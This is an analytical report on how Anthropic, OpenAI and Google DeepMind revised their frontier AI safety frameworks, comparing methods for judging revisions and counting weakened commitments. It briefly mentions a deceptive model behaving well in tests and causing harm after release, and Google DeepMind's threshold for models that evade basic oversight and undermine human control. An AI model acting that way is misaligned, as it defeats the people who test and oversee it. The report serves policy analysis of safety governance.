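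AI Lab Watch still considers the new version "totally inadequate", mainly because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Any safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk are good enough by definition, so the phrase does not help a reader identify safeguards that would fail. The biological threshold is also vague, since it could mean that a model enables nearly every novice to make a known weapon, or only one in ten thousand. For misalignment, OpenAI might accept good behaviour in tests as evidence, although a deceptive model could behave well in tests and cause harm only rarely after release.

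OpenAI also narrowed its promise to have qualified third parties audit its risk scores. It now seeks outside assessment only when it thinks a deployment warrants it. AI Lab Watch calls this "weaker but more honest" because it thinks OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

### Google DeepMind's search for earlier and sharper warnings

In 2024 Google DeepMind had not specified which safeguards each threshold would require, so later versions of its framework had to fill gaps as well as revise rules. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, present version 3.0 as a way to treat risks in proportion to their severity. The company sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling, and said it would continue to apply safeguards before models reached a CCL. It also described in more detail how it decides whether a risk is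 acceptable.

Version 3.0 also extended Google DeepMind's safety case reviews, in which the company must show that it has reduced risks to a manageable level. It had carried out these reviews before public launches, and now also requires them for large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research to a destabilizing degree. Such a model could do harm while helping to build its successors, before any customer has access to it.

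In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in some fields to spot less extreme risks sooner. These lower thresholds complement the sharper CCLs, because a definition that covers only the gravest threats may leave a larger number of dangerous abilities just below it, and TCLs can catch some of them. The new levels therefore help fill a gap in the framework, though Flynn and colleagues do not describe them as a repair.

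Google DeepMind mentions lessons from earlier versions but does not say what they were, so outsiders cannot check its claim that it corrected earlier problems as they can check Anthropic's account of its late evaluations. But the reasons it gives in these announcements are about how to find, assess and reduce risks. It does not argue there that a safeguard was too burdensome or that rivals would overtake it.

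### Better methods and smaller promises

A flaw in a method is a reason to replace it, but the replacement can be just as strict. For example, OpenAI's old way of scoring safeguards could miss jailbreaks, but OpenAI could have fixed that without adopting a vaguer standard or requiring fewer audits. Google DeepMind's argument for reviewing internal use supports an additional duty.

Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous tests supports replacing a sharp threshold with a reasoned judgment, but it does not explain why a company should do less when a model crosses the threshold. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed can act as if it has, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3. This caution would have become extremely expensive at higher levels, so the argument from ambiguity depends on the argument from cost.

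Slow governments, unattainable security and competition explain only why Anthropic lowered its obligations, though they may still be good reasons. If no company can reach SL5, promising that level of security amounts to promising to stop, and stopping might do little good. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and energize its rivals. But Anthropic had never paused under the old policy, so its experience could not confirm this. RAND's warning also supports only part of Anthropic's argument, because it concerns SL5, while GovAI points out that Anthropic moved the less demanding SL4 into its recommendations for the industry. The case for moving SL4 is mainly about time and cost.

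Both GovAI and AI Lab Watch give credit for honesty. A company that does not intend to keep a promise should say so. That justifies correcting the text, but the decision not to keep the promise needs a separate defence.

Some of the gains could have been made without the losses. Karnofsky considers the Roadmap incompatible with the old policy, because staff must know whether to pursue achievable goals or whatever would make risk very low. But he accepts that Anthropic could have published Risk Reports under the old rules, though he thinks the threat of a pause would have distorted them. He also grants that it would not obviously have been wrong to keep the old policy until Anthropic needed its escape clause.

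Anthropic has since taken some costly steps without waiting for its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and calls for legislation to limit how fast AI improves itself. The company also delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These steps are much smaller than a halt of several years, so they do not refute Anthropic's February argument, but they do suggest that it could have made more unilateral promises in RSP 3.0 than it did.

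## How to judge whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework

Critics and defenders of the revisions mostly agree on which sentences the companies changed, but often disagree on whether the changes strengthen or weaken the frameworks, partly because they compare versions in different ways. Some readers look for a "will" that has become a "may". Others score each version as a whole, track every promise from one version to the next, or ask whether a revision makes a catastrophe more likely. Readers using these four methods can reach different conclusions about the same sentence.

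Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research is a useful test case. The company uses it to identify models that speed up AI development, which could lead to other dangerous abilities sooner. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, a model reaches it only if it "has been used" in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the new wording.

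A change to a framework is material if it alters what a company has committed to do, not just the wording. A material change weakens the framework if the new text requires less of the company, and strengthens it if the new text requires more. Whether a revision made anyone safer is a separate question, since a company may delete a rule that never worked.

### Ranking verbs of obligation

The quickest method is to list the sentences in which a company commits itself to something and compare the force of each verb with its counterpart in the older version. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies change their frameworks, ranks the wording on four levels, from strongest to weakest:

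- "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain present-tense statement of what the company does;
- "intend to", "aim to" or "expect to";
- "may", "could" or "consider";
- "recommend" or "encourage".

This method catches some clear changes. One concerns safety cases, which are arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that after a model's release its safety case "will be updated through red-teaming", in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The commitment fell from the first level to the third.

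But a strong verb can introduce a weak promise. A company that "will consider" a pause has promised only to think about one. A company can also weaken a promise without changing the verb, for example by committing to test fewer models. Zhu decided against ranking verbs alone because most of the material changes in the study concerned something else, such as the scope of a promise or the person responsible for it.

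*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) ranks obligations by whether the people concerned can get around them. On its scale, a document can allow, encourage, request or demand an action. The paper finds that OpenAI's 2025 framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands none. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, controls the resources for the work and can decide without the group, so the paper counts even a sentence containing "will" as a request.

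This standard is more realistic about power inside a company, but it is so strict that many revisions wouldn't change the result. OpenAI's first framework also let its leadership decide without the advisory group, so by this standard it probably required nothing either. The ranking also requires some interpretation. Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities, partly because it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" on the grounds that they had no practical role. "Allows" would fit that evidence at least as well.

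Ranking verbs by how strongly they bind the company doesn't help in judging Google DeepMind's research threshold. The threshold describes a model, so it has no verb of obligation to rank. In both versions, the company may make certain releases only after a governance body approves the safety case. The duties attached to the threshold are therefore equally firm, and a reader who used this method alone would report no change.

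### Scoring each version against a rubric

A reader can judge a revision by scoring the old and new versions against the same rubric, which lists what a good framework should contain and gives a scale for scoring each item. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven broad criteria, graded from A to F. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies a much more detailed rubric to twelve companies.

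Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, with lower scores for discretionary wording such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

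Google DeepMind scored 20 percent overall, compared with 34 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI. The median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues compared a young field with industries that had decades to develop their practices. But a company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 54 percent.

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 while the study was under way, so Stelling and colleagues could also report how the revision affected its scores. They list five changes, all of which lowered them:

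| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Where the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks after release | Named four kinds of information to use, including attempted misuse and further tests | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Safety cases | "Will" be updated | "May" be updated | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Capability thresholds | Specific abilities and some numbers | Broader descriptions | Definition of thresholds; acceptable risk |
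| Other companies' models | No stated role in deployment decisions | Can count when Google judges how much risk its own release adds | Acceptable risk |
| Oversight | Named three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge to management |

The list is good evidence that the document became less specific, but it omits the revision's gains. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for harmful manipulation and a commitment to update the framework at least once a year, so the list doesn't show whether Google DeepMind's total score rose or fell.

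A rubric works best for comparing several companies at one date, because it judges them all on the same questions. But Stelling and colleagues point out that they scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could define a threshold clearly, score well for it and still set it far too high to catch a dangerous model. Small changes may also not affect the score, since the middle of the scale moves in steps of 25 points.

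Scores also depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

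By this rubric, the research threshold got worse. Stelling and colleagues cite the removal of "2x" as one of several places where Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise, along with changes to the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. Outsiders can argue about whether progress has doubled, but they have much less to go on when the only test is whether it has accelerated "substantially". The vaguer threshold could be either easier or harder to reach than the old one.

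### Tracing every commitment

Tracing each commitment from one version to the next is slower, but it shows what happened to it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could be found of twelve companies' frameworks. Seven companies had published more than one version. From these, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including those that appeared only in the later version.

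The reader first lists the commitments in the older text, meaning statements in which the company binds itself to a practice, however loosely. For each one, the reader looks for a passage on the same subject in the newer text, even if the company has moved or reworded it, and then looks for commitments that appear only in the newer text. The reader codes each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. For example, Anthropic moved its plans for security audits to its separate compliance framework in 2026.

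To decide whether a change is material, Zhu checks six aspects of the commitment:

- its scope, such as the models or risks it covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- the person or body responsible, including any outsider;
- the strength of the obligation, using the ranking of verbs;
- what the company will disclose, and to whom;
- the consequence that follows from a result.

A change in any one of these counts, but a new section number or a rewording with the same force does not. Tracing is therefore better than a rubric for finding changes that nobody thought to include in a list of good practices, and better than verb ranking for finding a promise that still uses "will" but covers less.

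Five of the twelve pairs come from the three companies compared here: two revisions by Anthropic (1.0 to 2.0 and 2.2 to 3.0), two by Google DeepMind (2.0 to 3.0 and 3.0 to 3.1) and OpenAI's only revision. Zhu did not trace Google DeepMind's first revision (1.0 to 2.0). Anthropic's smaller revisions are also missing from the main results, though Zhu traced the change from RSP 3.0 to 3.1 as a separate check.

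Some of Zhu's rules make the results look more negative. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened one aspect of a commitment and weakened another. Leaving out these 54 mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 percent. Both figures exclude new commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48 percent of all material changes. That estimate is probably too generous, since a company can add a trivial duty, but the result clearly depends a lot on how additions are counted.

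Zhu also gives every commitment the same weight, so a promise to stop training a dangerous model counts as much as a promise to review the framework every six months. Counting a long passage as three commitments instead of one can triple its effect on the totals. The totals therefore measure how often a company changed its promises in each direction, but not how much those changes mattered.

### How reliable is Zhu's coding?

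Anthropic's language model Claude helped make the first set of codes. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the others after checking 45 of them and changing one. The same model then repeated the coding three times without seeing the earlier results. For 249 rows, at least one of these runs differed from Zhu's codes, so Zhu re-examined those rows and compared them with a further blind coding by the model. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty rows.

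Zhu's findings on the direction of changes are more repeatable than its findings on whether companies disclosed them. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the six outcome codes, the three repeated runs agreed at 0.90 to 0.91, and the two other models agreed with Zhu at 0.92. Agreement fell to 0.78 when the model recoded the 249 disputed rows, which were presumably the hardest. On whether a company had announced a change, the two other models reached only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

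No second human coded the commitments independently, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation. The models followed a codebook that Zhu wrote, so their agreement shows mainly that they could apply its rules consistently, and the codes could still be wrong. All of the models also came from Anthropic, one of the companies studied. Nothing in the results suggests that this helped Anthropic, but a check by people or by another company's models would be more convincing. Zhu has published the texts, codes and instructions needed for such a check.

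The research threshold shows why outside checks are useful. Zhu coded the change as a weakening because Google DeepMind removed a number. But under the codebook, anything introduced by "e.g." is an illustration, and a change to an illustration is material only if it alters the rule. On a strict reading, deleting "(e.g. 2x)" might not count as a material change. Zhu's coding can still be defended, because the number was the only guide to what "substantially" meant and the dates 2020–2024 were part of the rule.

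The removal of "can" is a better reason for the code. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it could speed up AI progress to the required degree, whether or not anyone had used it for that purpose. Version 3.0 requires that someone has already done so. This clearly changes the trigger, but neither Zhu's note on the change nor the list by Stelling and colleagues mentions it.

Google DeepMind's 2x threshold in its second version may not be stricter than the 3x in its first, because the 3x applied only to algorithmic progress and the 2x applies to AI progress overall. Algorithmic progress is one source of AI progress, along with others such as greater computing power. If it accounted for half of the total and everything else stayed the same, tripling it would double AI progress overall, so the two thresholds could be equally strict.

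### Estimating the effect on risk

The fourth method starts from a hypothetical situation rather than the text. The reader imagines a model with some dangerous ability, works out what each version would require the company to do, and estimates how likely the company would be to comply. The reader then judges how much the difference in behaviour would change the chance of serious harm, including through its effect on rivals. GovAI reasoned this way about RSP 3.0 when it weighed the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause against its doubt that Anthropic would have kept it.

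Only this method answers the question most people care about. A stricter text may do little good, and Alaga and colleagues warn that commitments with weak evidence behind them can be "ineffective, misdirected, or even counterproductive". But the method also requires the most guesswork, because readers rarely know how a company would behave under pressure and cannot observe what would have happened under the previous version.

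Even past compliance can be hard to establish. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers how an outside reviewer might grade a company on each commitment in its framework, and warns that the grades could be "highly open to interpretation". A company can help by turning its commitments into specific controls that a reviewer can check. Without such checks, a reader may give a company too much credit or too little. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without reporting the test results its framework had promised to share. Other companies may take precautions they never publish.

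The new baseline could raise or lower the research threshold. Suppose that AI progress, on some agreed scale, ran at 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024 and at 15 points a year in 2025 and 2026. Under the old wording, a rate of about 20 would have met the threshold. The framework would now let Google take 15 as the historical rate and still require progress to double, which would raise the threshold to 30. It would also let Google average all seven years and treat a 50 percent increase as substantial, which would lower the threshold to about 17.

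The old wording was easier to check, though still hard to check fully. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many standard tests of AI models on one scale and uses it to measure the speed of progress. Outsiders could use such a scale to compare current progress with the 2020–2024 rate, but they would still have to show that AI models, rather than more computing power or staff, had caused the acceleration. Google has the best evidence on that question, and writes in version 3.0 that it may use information about its own progress to judge whether a model is near the threshold.

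Removing "can" is more likely to delay action, though version 3.0 also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use. But if a model reaches the threshold only after it has accelerated AI progress, a review triggered by the threshold will come too late.

Google uses its early warning tests to judge whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL. If those forecasts are accurate, the loss of "can" may make little difference, but otherwise Google could reach the dangerous stage before the extra duty takes effect. From the text, we can conclude that the trigger is weaker and its consequence wider, but not which change has the larger effect on risk.

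### Direction and distance

A reader can tell whether a company loosened its rules by comparing its new text with its old one. Finding out whether the companies became more alike requires comparing their texts with each other at two dates. People often merge these questions when they speak of a "race to the bottom", but companies can loosen their rules without becoming more alike, and they can also converge by tightening them.

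| Pattern | Definition | What the texts would show |
|---|---|---|
| Converged | The distance between the companies' rules shrank | Companies that once differed now cover similar risks, set similar thresholds and require similar action |
| Diverged | The distance grew | One company adds a duty, such as outside review, while another drops it or never adopts it |
| Loosened together | Each company weakened its own rules more than it strengthened them | Each company's later text has higher thresholds, weaker verbs, narrower scope or milder consequences than its earlier one |

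Suppose three companies require security levels of 5, 4 and 3 for the same dangerous model. If all three move to level 2, they have loosened together and converged. If they move to 4, 3 and 2, they have loosened together, but the gaps between them haven't changed. If they move to 4, 2 and 1, they have loosened together and diverged. If all three adopt level 5, they have converged without loosening. "Together" means only that the companies moved in the same direction. It would take other evidence to show that they coordinated or copied one another.

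Verb ranking and tracing are better suited to judging whether a framework got stronger or weaker, because they compare it with the company's earlier versions. But a company that promised little in its first framework has little to remove, so a short list of weakenings doesn't mean its current rules are strict.

A rubric can help measure how far apart the companies' frameworks are if someone scores all of them at both dates, but the total scores are a poor guide. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals were one point apart, yet Anthropic scored 49 percent for governance and OpenAI 35, while OpenAI did better on identifying and analysing risks. Wording is also a poor guide, because companies can mean quite different things by "appropriate" safeguards or use different names for much the same protection. To measure the distance between frameworks, a reader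 has to compare what each company would do in the same situation.

Both questions also need separate answers for each part of a framework. The companies could start covering the same risks but differ more in how they respond when a model poses one. There is no agreed way to weigh a new risk category against a dropped promise to stop, so an overall verdict on a framework depends on how much weight the reader gives each.

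## How much each company changed, and in which direction

Zhu tracked how each commitment changed across five revisions by the three companies. In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Share of earlier commitments changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 78% |
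| RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 87% |
| PF Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 78% |
| FSF 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 70% |
| FSF 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 41% |

Zhu does not publish the shares in the last column. Each share is the number of earlier commitments that changed, in either direction, divided by the number of commitments in the earlier version. For FSF 3.0, Zhu's tables list both 23 and 24 changed commitments. The 70 percent share uses 23, and using 24 would make it 73 percent.

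### How much changed

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was the most thorough, with only nine of the 69 commitments in RSP 2.2 kept in version 3.0 without a material change. OpenAI left nine of 41 commitments unchanged, and Google DeepMind left about ten of 33 unchanged in September 2025. In four of the five revisions, readers could not assume that any particular old commitment still applied.

The shares do not measure how fast a company changed its rules, because the time between versions varies. OpenAI's revision came sixteen months after its previous version, while FSF 3.1 came seven months after the version it replaced.

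Google DeepMind changed two-fifths of its earlier commitments in version 3.1, more than the version number suggests. Zhu found that Anthropic's version 3.1, published the same month, weakened only four of 60 commitments, or about 7 percent, and added one.

### How additions affect the result

Across the five revisions, the companies weakened 156 of the 189 commitments they changed, or 83 percent. That figure leaves out 77 additions. If every addition counts as a strengthening, 156 of 266 changes, or 59 percent, were weakenings.

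| Revision | Weakenings, leaving out additions | Weakenings, if every addition is a strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 of 57 (82%) | 47 of 79 (59%) |
| RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 of 60 (93%) | 56 of 86 (65%) |
| PF Beta to 2 | 30 of 32 (94%) | 30 of 42 (71%) |
| FSF 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 24 (71%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| FSF 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| All five | 156 of 189 (83%) | 156 of 266 (59%) |

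Weakenings are the majority in four of the five revisions, whether or not additions are counted. The result for FSF 3.0 is fragile. With additions included, it has 17 weakenings and 15 changes in the other direction, so recoding one weakening as a strengthening would produce a tie.

Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 156 weakenings. Its policy contains nearly twice as many commitments as either of the other two, and Zhu traced two full rewrites of it. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings falls to 74 percent, or 52 percent when additions are counted.

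Google DeepMind's record is more mixed than it appears from the combined figures. Over its two traced revisions, it weakened 23 existing commitments, strengthened 17 and added 19. If the additions count as strengthening, it strengthened more than it weakened, by 36 to 23.

How much the additions should count depends on their content. Anthropic's 26 additions in RSP 3.0 presumably include much of what it now has to put in its Risk Reports, which GovAI regards as a real gain. Other additions may require very little. Under Zhu's rules, a statement that a company "may" do something counts as a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind says in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it "may also apply" its checks for increased capability to non-frontier models. A new sentence of this kind counts as an addition, even though the company could ignore it without breaking any promise.

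New text can also loosen the rules. Under a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or compressing an existing one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original was below the High threshold. Zhu codes this footnote as a weakening, so the weakenings already include at least some new permissions. But Zhu does not sort the additions by how much they require, and even an empty addition counts as a strengthening. The 59 percent is therefore a lower limit, if the rest of the coding is right.

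A change labelled "weakened" can also be a trade-off. RSP 2.2 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Zhu treats the Risk Reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months as a weaker successor to this rule. Reviews on a fixed schedule can miss a sudden jump in ability, which the fourfold trigger was meant to catch, but they can also happen sooner than the old rule would have required.

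The counts are also of little use for judging changes to a framework's central promise, to act when a model becomes dangerous. Zhu found 480 material changes across all seven companies that had revised their frameworks. Only 60, or one in eight, concern the action that a test result requires. Another 86 concern governance, and many others concern how a company tests its models or what it publishes.

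### Why FSF 3.1 runs against the trend

FSF 3.1 is the only one of the five revisions that strengthens its framework in more places than it weakens it. Its two main changes both place more demands on Google DeepMind. One is a set of lower thresholds, and the other is a higher security standard for models that could help people cause severe harm.

The new thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), describe abilities that could lead to "significant" harm, whereas CCLs describe abilities that could lead to "severe" harm. Under FSF 3.0, a model that had not reached a CCL automatically counted as posing an acceptable level of severe risk. Under FSF 3.1, a model must also be below the TCLs to count automatically. If it reaches one, Google DeepMind has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and a governance body must accept that risk before the model goes to outside users. A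 model that reaches a CCL also needs a safety case.

There are two TCLs so far. The first covers models that could help people with low to medium resources carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The second, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, covers models that can work out details of their own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this second level when the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

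Google DeepMind makes firmer commitments for this second TCL than it did in version 3.0, where it described almost the same ability but called that part of the document "illustrative only" and said that automated monitoring "may be applied". It now says it will periodically assess the risks of any model at this level, including risky uses inside the company, and will add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also dropped a higher level, for models whose dangerous reasoning a monitor could no longer catch, for which version 3.0 had offered no safeguard beyond further research.

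The security change applies to CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. FSF 3.0 recommended the second level on RAND's scale for all of these. FSF 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which Google DeepMind defines as RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. The extra measures may include:

- teams that look for threats from the company's own staff;
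- background checks on people with sensitive access;
- searches of training data for signs of tampering;
- mock attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers;
- a security response at all hours.

Google DeepMind says even higher security levels are probably not warranted for cyberattack capabilities, because they would slow innovation and defenders could also use AI. The new level is higher than the old one but is still a recommendation, not a minimum, so the company can accept less if it judges its existing security adequate.

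A smaller edit in FSF 3.1 also tightens the text. Under FSF 3.0, a model at a CCL posed an acceptable risk if, "for example", its safeguards met certain conditions. FSF 3.1 lists similar conditions but drops "for example", which leaves less room to approve a model on other grounds.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, calls the update a meaningful improvement and suggests that other companies consider thresholds like the TCLs. But the reviewer notes that the weapons TCL and CCL differ only in the severity of the harm, and that the framework does not explain when "significant" harm becomes "severe". The distinction matters because only a CCL requires a safety case. The reviewer also finds the stealth threshold vague because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The new governance section does not specify who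 can block a release.

Google DeepMind relaxed some rules in the same revision:

- FSF 3.0 required a new risk assessment when an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under FSF 3.1, the company must also believe that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.
- It may skip the full capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A governance body must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.
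- It had promised to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises to review it.

The most important of these changes is probably that Google DeepMind can now decide an improvement is harmless before it runs the full tests, although it may use lighter tests to inform that decision.

FSF 3.1 kept the main changes by which the previous revision had weakened the framework. It still sets no numerical threshold for accelerating AI research, still says only that safety cases "may" be updated, and still does not name the three oversight councils. Google DeepMind mostly expanded parts of its framework that had been thin, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had more detailed promises to remove.

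### The revisions that Zhu did not trace

Zhu did not trace five of Anthropic's eight revisions (versions 2.1, 2.2, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4). If they resembled RSP 3.1, they would barely change the totals. But a small update can still be important. RSP 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research, according to an Anthropic changelog that Zhu reproduces, and that threshold helps determine when the company needs an outside review.

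Google DeepMind's first revision, in February 2025, is the larger gap because the company has made only three revisions. The table compares the first two versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It lists the main changes rather than every commitment, so its rows are not comparable with Zhu's counts.

| Subject | FSF 1.0 | FSF 2.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Five levels, none assigned to a CCL | A recommended RAND level for each misuse CCL | Strengthened |
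| Safeguards before release | Four levels, none assigned to a CCL | An approved safety case for every misuse CCL | Strengthened |
| Models that undermine human control | A topic for future work | Two exploratory CCLs, with monitoring at the first | Added |
| Full automation of AI research | Threshold set at a fraction of human labour costs | Threshold set at a competitive cost | Strengthened |
| Oversight | No governance section | Governance bodies approve response plans, with three councils named as examples | Added |
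| Telling governments | "Exploring" when to alert others | Aims to share information about serious unmitigated risks | Strengthened |
| Weapons | Two CCLs, for biological weapons only | One CCL for all four weapon types, but none for experts making novel agents | Mixed |
| Testing | Aims for fixed intervals | Intends to test "regularly" | Weakened |
| Autonomy | One CCL | None | Weakened |
| Safeguards not ready | "Would" pause or take other steps | "May" pause | Weakened |
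| Other companies | No condition | Adoption "may depend" on what they do | Weakened |

On balance, FSF 2.0 strengthened the framework, mainly because FSF 1.0 had required so little. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized FSF 1.0 for containing no advance commitments and for not connecting safeguards to test results or any other trigger. FSF 2.0 made that connection. Once a model reached a misuse CCL, Google DeepMind could make it generally available only after a governance body had approved the safety case. The company explains in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it thought all critical capabilities deserved this process.

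Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The rule on safety cases covered only general release, so the company could still give a model to a restricted group without a safety case. FSF 3.0 later extended the rule to all external releases. Google DeepMind also based the new process on a deployment level from FSF 1.0 that was stricter in two ways. That level required the company to set a limit on the number of incidents in advance, and it required a red team to validate the safeguards before release. FSF 2.0 contains neither requirement.

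The security levels in FSF 2.0 are recommendations to the whole industry, which puts them at the bottom of Zhu's ranking of verbs. They may also be lower than readers of FSF 1.0 expected. In that version, the first step above ordinary industry practice corresponded roughly to RAND's third level, whereas FSF 2.0 recommends RAND's second level for weapons and cyberattack capabilities. The two versions cite different RAND documents, so the levels may not match exactly. FSF 1.0 had not assigned its levels to any CCL, so the lower recommendation did not replace an earlier promise.

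The new wording on testing is clearly weaker, even though "aim" and "intend" are equally strong. FSF 1.0 gave sixfold and three-month intervals, which an auditor could have checked. These intervals also determined the safety margin, because the company had to choose warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before it came within one interval of a CCL. FSF 2.0 still promises a warning before the next round of tests, but does not say how far apart the rounds will be.

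A reader who cares most about the promise to pause could reasonably conclude that FSF 2.0, released in February 2025, weakened Google DeepMind's framework. Judged by its link between thresholds and safeguards, the framework became tighter in that version, looser in September 2025 and tighter again in April 2026, a pattern neither of the other two companies followed.

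## Risk categories dropped, narrowed, added and restored

Each company's framework sets thresholds to test for and promises safeguards only for the risks it lists. All three companies have changed their lists since 2023, and the table tracks six kinds of risk across the versions. Anthropic's column mostly starts with RSP 2.0, because the first policy sorted models into broad levels and had few thresholds for particular risks.

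| Risk | Anthropic (RSP) | OpenAI (PF) | Google DeepMind (FSF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold since 2.0; a second, higher one since 2.1 | Tracked in both versions | Biological only in 1.0; chemical added in 2.0; lower TCL added in 3.1 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Same thresholds as biological in 2.0 to 2.2; none since 3.0 | Tracked in Beta; Research Category in version 2 | None in 1.0; covered since 2.0 |
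| Cyberattacks | On a list for investigation until 2.2; absent since 3.0 | Tracked in both versions | Covered in every version |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No threshold in any version | Tracked in Beta; removed in version 2 | CCL since 3.0 |
| Autonomy and misalignment | Self-replication threshold in 1.0; checkpoint for further tests in 2.0 to 2.2; sabotage category since 3.0 | Autonomy tracked in Beta; four Research Categories in version 2 | Autonomy CCL in 1.0; exploratory levels for deception in 2.0; TCL for stealth in 3.1 |
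| Automated AI research | One threshold in 2.0, two in 2.1 and 2.2, one since 3.0 | Part of autonomy in Beta; its own Tracked Category in version 2 | Covered in every version |

### Persuasion

OpenAI (2023) graded persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders, reasoning that a model could produce content of the same quality at almost no cost. A model scored low if its content was about as persuasive as a poor article, and medium if it matched a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. It scored high if it could match "a country-wide change agent", which would let it dramatically affect elections, and critical if it could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI thought a model at the critical level would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

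In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and gave two main reasons. It said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for showing where online content comes from. It also said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which cover only severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It said it would address persuasion through its other policies, including by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating covert influence operations.

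Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he did not think this excused OpenAI, and he cited the old definition of critical persuasion against it. He also reported a response from OpenAI's own o3 model that described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. The o3 response is weak evidence, but the old definition is a serious problem for OpenAI. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest could presumably get thousands of people killed, for example by persuading the staff of a power grid or a weapons programme.

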